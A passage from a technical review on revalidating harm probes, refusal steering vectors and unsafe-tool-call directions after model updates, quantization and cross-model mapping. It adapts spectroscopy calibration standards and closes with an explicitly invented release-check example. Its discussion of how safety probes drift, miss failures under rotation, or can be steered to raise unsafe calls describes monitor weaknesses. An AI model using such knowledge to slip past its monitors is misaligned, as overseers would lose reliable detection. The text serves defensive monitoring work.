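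These results do not show whether the mapped or the native direction is better, because each was applied at its own steering strength. In Llama, the native direction was applied at twice the strength of the mapped one. Comparing them at strengths that produce the same size of effect would avoid this problem.

Random directions changed the rate of unsafe calls in the larger models by at most 1.6 points. In Llama-3.1-70B, however, a direction computed from shuffled labels increased the rate by 46.5 points, more than the mapped direction's 27.5. The mapped direction's increase therefore does not show that the map carried over information specific to unsafe calls. The measured decrease in this model also ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on the judge.

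Bonás and colleagues also tried to learn directions from the behaviour of a 4-bit (NF4) copy. They ran the same requests through the original model and the copy, then used the copy's unsafe calls as labels for the original's activations. This can help when the original rarely makes unsafe calls and the copy makes more, because it provides more examples. The 4-bit copies of Qwen and Ministral made more unsafe calls than the originals, but the copy of Llama made fewer.

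In the three smaller models, the effects of directions based on the copy's labels and directions based on the original's own labels differed by at most 1.8 points, but the intervals were too wide to show that the two were equivalent. In a separate test that ran the tools in simulated environments, steering Llama-3.1-8B away from unsafe calls with the copy-based direction reduced the share of unsafe runs from 59.5% to 41.5%. Bonás and colleagues did not map these copy-based directions into the larger models.

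### Why a good probe may steer badly

Alpman and Altun also tried writing mapped activations or weights into the target, but these early experiments failed the criteria they had set in advance, so they limited their study to monitoring. The failure seems to conflict with the successful steering described above, particularly since their probes transferred well.

Part of the explanation is that monitoring and steering work best with different directions. Sadeghi and Becker showed this with a series of directions

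w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how much the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe that divides by the variances, while a very large one gives the difference of means. In the invented example above, the direction is (1, 50) at λ = 0 but about (0.67, 0.25) at λ = 2. The difference of means is (4, 0.5), which is 82 degrees from the former and only 13 degrees from the latter.

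The steering comparisons again used strengths that disturbed neutral text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the probes that were best for monitoring had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. The best λ for steering was at least three times the best λ for monitoring, and usually much larger. The probes that were best for monitoring had only 21–64% of the difference of means' steering effect for truthfulness, but steered about as well for sentiment.

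Sadeghi and Becker found the same pattern in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer they tested. Some directions between the two extremes steered sentiment 27–56% more strongly than the difference of means. But this advantage shrank or disappeared when they computed the directions from the same kind of text that they steered, so the difference of means remains a sensible default.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found a similar difference using directions trained to change a model's output. In a test on birth years in Llama-2-7B, an ordinary least-squares probe was 85 degrees from such a direction, while a ridge probe was 26 degrees away when its penalty was chosen by how well the probe worked for interventions.

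This cannot be the whole explanation, because Alpman and Altun's best probes were themselves differences of means. Another reason is that a probe can still work with a much larger error in its angle than a steering vector can. On MATH-500, their mapped probes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the target model's own probes, yet they kept about 95% of the above-chance AUROC. A steering vector at that angle would need 7.7 times the strength to move the activation as far along the target's own direction, and nearly all of the movement would be in other directions.

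Writing a whole activation into the target is harder still, because the map must reproduce everything that the later layers use. Even with 20,000 anchors, Alpman and Altun's Procrustes map explained only 41% of the variation in the target's activations. In *VERS*, the mapped steering direction worked in every larger model, but whole activations transferred less well. *VERS* used the small model's system for describing activations in words to rebuild the activations of two larger models. The rebuilt activations retained only 33–39% of the variation, compared with 63% in the small model.

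## How should a transferred direction be checked, and when should it be extracted again?

The most reliable check is to test the direction on the target model with prompts that were not used to fit, map or tune it. This means counting hits and false alarms for a probe, or measuring the effect over a range of strengths for a steering vector. Anyone who still has the labeled prompts should also extract the direction again and compare the old and new versions on the same tests, because extraction usually takes only a few hundred short runs of the model.

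### What the spectroscopy standards require

ISO 12099, the international guideline for near-infrared analysis of animal feed and cereals, requires chemists to check a calibration on at least 20 samples that were not used to make it, such as new factory batches or a new crop. Each sample must also be carefully analyzed in a laboratory. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the same text under the title *Animal Feeding Stuffs, Cereals and Milled Cereal Products* (2023).

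The chemist first tests the average error, called the bias. It counts as real if it is larger than

t × SEP / √n

where n is the number of samples, SEP (the standard error of prediction) is the standard deviation of the errors around their average, and t comes from a table. For 20 samples, t is 2.09. If moisture predictions have an SEP of 0.5 percentage points, the limit is 2.09 × 0.5 / √20 = 0.23 points. An average error of 0.1 could then be chance, but one of 0.4 calls for a correction.

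The next test fits a straight line that predicts the laboratory values from the calibration's values. Its slope b should be 1:

t = |b − 1| × √(n − 1) × (spread of predictions / spread of residuals)

With 20 samples and spreads of 2 and 1, a slope of 1.2 gives t = 1.7, which is below the threshold of 2.09 and could be chance. A slope of 1.3 gives t = 2.6, which is above it. ISO 12099 generally advises against correcting the slope unless the samples or the instrument are of a new type, and anyone who corrects it must test the result on fresh samples.

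*Standard Practices for Infrared Multivariate Quantitative Analysis* (2000), from the standards body ASTM, recommends at least 20 validation samples for a calibration with up to five latent variables, and four per latent variable for a calibration with more. The samples should cover 95% of the calibration's range, and at least 95% of the laboratory values should fall within the calibration's confidence limits. The current edition dates from 2024.

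ASTM also requires at least one full validation of each transfer procedure. After that, a few control samples are enough for further transfers to the same type of instrument. Maintenance on a spectrometer counts as a transfer if it noticeably changes the readings. Updating a language model is much like this kind of maintenance.

Both standards limit a calibration to samples like those used to build and test it. ASTM's outlier tests check for spectra that lie beyond the calibration's range, show an unknown ingredient, or fall in a gap between groups of calibration samples. Under ISO 12099, users should not rely on results for spectral outliers.

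The chemist keeps checking the calibration once it is in use. ISO 12099 calls for measuring a stable control sample at least once a day and gives 5 to 10 laboratory analyses a week as enough to monitor accuracy. The chemist plots each difference between the laboratory and instrument results, and investigates if one point lies more than 3 SEP from zero, two out of three lie more than 2 SEP from zero, or nine in a row fall on the same side of zero. If errors are equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that any given nine consecutive points all fall on the same side is 1 in 256.

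### The same tests for a language model

Most of these requirements have a counterpart for probes and steering vectors.

| Spectroscopy | Language models |
|---|---|
| Independent samples with laboratory values | New prompts with labels |
| Bias test | Shift in the scores of stored harmless prompts |
| Slope test | Effect measured across a range of steering strengths |
| Outlier test | Check for prompts unlike the validation prompts |
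| Daily control sample | Fixed prompts with recorded scores and replies |
| Weekly laboratory analyses | Human labels for a random sample of traffic |

A probe with a threshold gives a yes or no, so average error is a poor measure of it. *Standard Practice for Validation of Empirically Derived Multivariate Calibrations*, a separate ASTM practice, covers such calibrations. It measures the fraction of negative samples that the test correctly identifies and, in the 2008 edition, the same fraction for positive samples. For a harm probe, these are the share of harmless requests it lets through and the share of harmful requests it flags.

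Twenty prompts are too few to measure a probe's hit rate or false-alarm rate. If a probe catches 18 of 20 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true hit rate runs from 68% to 99%. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval runs from about 85% to 94%. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 460 harmless prompts.

The test should also compare the probe with a text-only classifier, which performs the same whichever model is running.

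An outlier test is harder to copy from chemistry. Chemists measure how far a spectrum is from the calibration samples in a space of a few latent variables. A comparable test for a language model would first reduce the activations to a few principal components, because a few hundred prompts cannot determine how activations vary in all 4,096 dimensions. The test would also need refitting on each new model.

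Control prompts are simpler to use than control samples. A clear change in a fixed prompt's score means that the weights, the chat template or the software has changed.

### Resetting the threshold

In several earlier experiments, a frozen probe still ranked inputs well after the model changed, but its threshold no longer worked. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports the same pattern for thresholds set to give a 5% false-alarm rate on the original model. The threshold drifted less when the update started from a post-trained model than from a base model.

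One repair is to reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, as Lee and colleagues did. The number of prompts limits how precisely the threshold can be set. For a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate will usually lie between about 2% and 8% with 200 prompts, and between 3.6% and 6.4% with 1,000.

The other repair, which needs no labels, is to set the new threshold so that it flags the same share of ordinary traffic as the old one did, say 2%. This works best when the same texts go through both models. If the traffic differs, a change in the mix of requests can make the new threshold wrong. For example, if harmful requests have risen to 3% of traffic, a threshold that flags only 2% misses at least a third of them.

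Neither repair helps if the direction itself has turned too far. Duan also tested realigning the new model's activations with the old ones without using labels, which repaired every outdated probe that needed repair. But realignment can't restore separation that the new model has lost, as happened in some of Cao and colleagues' fine-tunes. Duan recommends rechecking probes after every fine-tune by default.

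### Why one steering strength is not enough

Researchers often report a steering vector's transfer as a gain ratio, which is the effect in the new setting divided by the effect in the old one at the same strength. A ratio below 1 can mean that the vector needs more strength or that its maximum effect has fallen.

Suppose the effect at strength α is

effect = C × α / (α + m)

where C is the maximum effect and m is the strength that produces half of it. In the source model, C is 90 points and m is 4. In target A, m has doubled to 8. In target B, C has fallen to 60.

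| Strength | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| 16 | 72 | 60 | 48 |
| 40 | 82 | 75 | 55 |

At a strength of 4, both targets have a gain ratio of 0.67. Doubling the strength restores the source's effect at every point on the curve in target A, but no strength can produce more than 60 points in target B.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* shows the problem in real models. Pinto steered refusal in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the same model uses tools over several turns. The table covers three of the tests that increased the steered behaviour.

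| Model | Strength for half the effect, chat | Strength for half the effect, agent | Gain ratio, from low to high strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 2.01 to 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 10.05 to 0.84 |

In all five tests that allowed the comparison, the vector seemed weaker in the agent setting at some strengths and stronger at others. A shift in the required strength described the data from each of these tests better than a change in the size of the effect. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, each compared at a single strength, had nearly identical ratios of 1.00 and 1.04, although Llama needed more strength as an agent and Qwen needed less.

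The shift was hard to predict. Activations were 9–14% shorter in the agent setting in every case, so rescaling the strength by activation length would have moved it the same way for every model. The actual shifts went both up and down, although only Llama shifted upward, and that result is not statistically significant in a stricter analysis. Pinto's formula for forecasting the shift predicted the wrong sign for the next model tested, Gemma-3-12B. These experiments compare two settings of the same model, but a single ratio is just as ambiguous when comparing two versions.

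Pinto's rules are a reasonable template for testing a transferred vector. Under these rules, the tester uses at least five strengths that span a factor of four or more and lie on both sides of the half-effect point. The tester also runs at least five random directions of equal length, and ignores results beyond the strength at which the real direction no longer stands out from them. In one test on OLMo-2-7B, steering worked almost perfectly at a strength of 30 but had no effect at 43, because the output had become incoherent. When a curve was fitted to all the points, the agent seemed to need 20 more units of strength than the chat model, but its observed half-effect point was 3.6 units lower than the chat model's.

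Each strength also needs a test of ordinary ability and a test on harmless requests that sound harmful, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. The fairest way to compare two vectors is at the strengths that produce the same effect, as in the matched-effect tests of quantized models.

### What a cosine should be compared with

Extracting a direction twice from the same model gives different results because of sampling noise, so the cosine between the two results is the baseline for comparing an old direction with a new one.

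Braun's convergence curves give an idea of the size of this noise, but they understate it, because his 500-pair reference direction included the same pairs as the smaller samples. Suppose the true direction has length 1 and the average of n pairs has a random error of squared length s²/n, roughly at right angles to it. Then

two separate sets of n pairs: cosine = 1 / (1 + s²/n)
n pairs against all N: cosine = √[(1 + s²/N) / (1 + s²/n)]

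With Braun's typical cosine of 0.95 at n = 150 and N = 500, the second formula gives s² ≈ 24. The first formula then gives a cosine of 0.86 between directions extracted from two separate sets of 150. Someone who extracts the old direction from one such set and the new direction from another should therefore expect a cosine of 0.86 even if the model hasn't changed.

Dividing the observed cosine by this baseline corrects for the noise. For example, an observed cosine of 0.80 suggests that the direction turned by 37 degrees, but dividing by the baseline of 0.86 gives 0.93, which corresponds to a turn of only 22 degrees.

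One can measure the baseline by splitting the prompts in half and extracting a direction from each half on the same model. If these two directions have a cosine of c, directions from two separate prompt sets of the full size would have a cosine of about 2c / (1 + c). For c = 0.86, that is 0.92.

When both models are given the same prompts, as in Bhandari and Wade's tests of quantization, the two directions share most of their sampling error, so this division no longer applies. The baseline still helps to judge whether the change in the model has a larger effect than choosing different prompts.

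The prompt format also has to stay the same, because Braun's seven formats produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosine similarities as low as 0.07.

### Can a drift score give early warning?

A drift score compares two models' activations without testing any particular direction. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) computes the cosine distance between every pair of texts in each model and checks whether the pairs rank in the same order in both. The score is 1 minus the rank correlation, so 0% means the order is identical.

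Across 23 base models and their chat versions, the average drift was 25%, while CKA, a common alternative measure, gave only 13%. In a separate test, 8-bit quantization caused a drift of 0.7% and 4-bit quantization 3.6%. An alarm set at 5%, the level Raju used in another experiment, would on average go off for a chat version but not for a 4-bit copy. This roughly fits the evidence that quantization disturbs directions less than further training does.

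The evidence linking drift to real failures is much weaker. Raju found that drift correlated strongly with lost accuracy (0.90 to 0.94), but he tested this only in models he had disturbed artificially with noise, quantization or LoRA-style weight changes. For the 23 real chat versions, he measured only drift. The three drift measures he compared predicted lost accuracy about equally well, but differed more in false alarms. When noise had barely changed accuracy, a score based on Procrustes alignment raised an alarm in 44% of cases, compared with 7% for both Raju's score and CKA. Tsatsos's frozen probes kept nearly all their AUROC on chat models, so an alarm at 5% could often go off when a probe still works.

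The drift score can also miss a failure. Rotating all the activations could make a frozen direction stop working completely, but the drift would be zero because every distance between texts stays the same.

A stable geometry also doesn't mean that steering will work. Raju tested a related label-free score, which measures how consistent a single model's distances are across its coordinates. Its correlation with steering success was only 0.10 on a sentiment dataset. A version that used labels reached 0.89 to 0.97, about as good as a standard measure of class separation. Steering here meant shifting sentence embeddings until a classifier made mistakes, which is very different from steering generated text.

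In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained toxicity classifiers on embeddings from two Qwen models, then disturbed the embeddings to simulate a model update. At a drift of about 2%, AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

Sahoo and colleagues simulated the drift, and it was probably far larger than their paper suggests. The abstract equates a drift of 0.02 with a turn of about 1 degree. But if they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, the noise vector's length is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, which turns a vector of length 1 by about 31 degrees. The noise also differed from text to text, whereas a real update changes related texts in related ways. One variant shifted every embedding by the same small vector, which should hardly change the ranking. The paper reports a collapse there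 too, so the shift may not have been applied as described. Sahoo and colleagues also caution that real updates may cause different drift. In Duan's tests, real quantization barely changed the typical probe's AUROC.

Average confidence is a poor way to detect that a classifier has stopped working. When the classifiers had become useless, their average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of their mistakes came with a confidence above 0.8. A drift score can help decide which probes to check first, but testing whether a probe still works requires labeled prompts.

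### Reuse, rescale, map or extract again

The choice depends mostly on what material has survived and what the tests find.

| Choice | When it makes sense | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse unchanged | Quantized copies and light updates that pass the tests | Test prompts |
| Rescale | The ranking or the curve's shape holds, but the threshold or strength has moved | Harmless prompts or traffic for a threshold, a new strength sweep for a vector |
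| Map | The coordinates differ and the labeled prompts are gone | Anchor prompts and access to both models |
| Refresh with a few labels | The old direction still partly works | A few labeled prompts |
| Extract again | The labeled prompts survive | One run per prompt |

Extracting a direction takes little compute, because the difference of means needs only one pass over each prompt and no text generation. Searching for the best layer and testing the strength take longer, but a transferred vector also needs a strength test. Alpman and Altun found that mapping saves little when labels are available.

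With very few labels, the old direction can still be the better one. Under the noise model above, a direction from n pairs has a cosine of 1 / √(1 + s²/n) with the true one. It becomes more accurate than a frozen direction that is off by an angle θ once

n > s² / tan² θ

The table applies this to two kinds of prompt in Braun's data. The noisier kind needed 150 pairs to reach a cosine of 0.95 with the direction from the full set. The more consistent kind needed ten. Those prompts tell the model to show or avoid the behaviour and stop before the answer.

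| Angle of the old direction | Pairs needed, noisier prompts | Pairs needed, consistent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 781 | 36 |
| 19° | 205 | 10 |
| 30° | 73 | 4 |
| 43° | 28 | 2 |

In the measured cases, 4-bit quantization turned the direction by at most 19 degrees, so a small new extraction can easily be worse than the old vector. After a fine-tune that turns the direction by 43 degrees, a small new extraction will usually be better. These comparisons consider only the angle, which does not fully determine the steering effect.

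Refreshing combines the old direction with a small new extraction, much as spiking adds a few new samples to an old calibration. If the two directions are each 30 degrees from the true one and their errors are unrelated, their average is about 22 degrees from it.

Transfer is most useful when the labeled texts are unavailable or the new model rarely shows the behaviour. If a model makes an unsafe tool call in 1% of its replies, collecting 128 examples takes about 12,800 replies. Transferring a direction from an older model that made such calls more often avoids that work. The refusal direction doesn't have this problem, because its labels describe the requests, not the model's replies. But a newly extracted direction may have little control over refusal, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found, so both the transferred and the newly extracted direction need a steering test.

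### A worked release check

Suppose a company has a chat model, a harm probe that reads the last token of the request, and a refusal vector taken from the last token of the template. The company fine-tunes the model on customer-support conversations and plans to release a 4-bit copy. It still has the 256 prompts it used to extract the refusal vector. All the numbers below are invented.

The first step is to test the models without steering. Testing the fine-tuned model at 16 bits as well separates the effect of fine-tuning from that of quantization. The company uses 300 harmful requests, 300 harmless ones that sound harmful, 300 math problems and 1,000 ordinary requests.

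| Test | Original | Fine-tuned, 16 bits | Fine-tuned, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 94% | 71% | 68% |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Math problems solved | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| Old probe, AUROC | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Old probe, harmful requests flagged | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| Old probe, ordinary requests flagged | 5% | 11% | 12% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the lost refusals. The probe still ranks requests well, but its false alarms have more than doubled. The company uses the 1,000 ordinary requests to reset the probe's threshold, then tests it on 1,000 others. The probe now flags 5.6% of the new ordinary requests and 87% of the harmful ones. A text-only classifier with the same false-alarm rate catches 70% of the harmful requests, so the company keeps the probe.

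Next, it runs the 256 stored prompts through the 4-bit model and extracts the refusal direction at the same layer and token position as before. The new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the old one. On the original model, directions extracted from each half of the prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with each other, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain all of the change.

The company then scales the old vector, the new vector and five random vectors to the same length and tests each at five strengths. The random column shows the average result for the five random vectors.

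| Strength | Harmful refused: old / new / random | Harmless but alarming refused: old / new | Math solved: old / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 / 68 / 68% | 4 / 4% | 80 / 80% |
| 0.5 | 75 / 79 / 68% | 5 / 5% | 80 / 80% |
| 1 | 83 / 89 / 69% | 8 / 6% | 79 / 80% |
| 1.5 | 89 / 94 / 68% | 12 / 8% | 78 / 79% |
| 2 | 94 / 97 / 70% | 18 / 14% | 76 / 78% |
| 3 | 96 / 98 / 74% | 41 / 35% | 61 / 66% |

Both vectors work, and the random ones have little effect up to a strength of 2. The old vector restores the original 94% at a strength of 2, and the new one does so at 1.5. At those strengths, the model refuses 18% of the harmless but alarming requests with the old vector and 8% with the new one. With 300 requests, the 95% interval for this 10-point difference is roughly 5 to 15 points. The company chooses the new vector at 1.5.

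The company chose that strength using these prompts, so the results are slightly optimistic. It therefore repeats the test at 1.5 on new prompts, and releases the model only if refusals, false refusals and math accuracy stay within limits it set in advance. If the labeled prompts had been lost, the company could have released the old vector at a strength of 2 and accepted more false refusals, or retrained the model to refuse.

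After release, the company runs 50 fixed prompts every day and has people label a random sample of traffic every week, including requests the probe did not flag. It repeats the full check whenever the weights, chat template or quantization format changes, since two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently.
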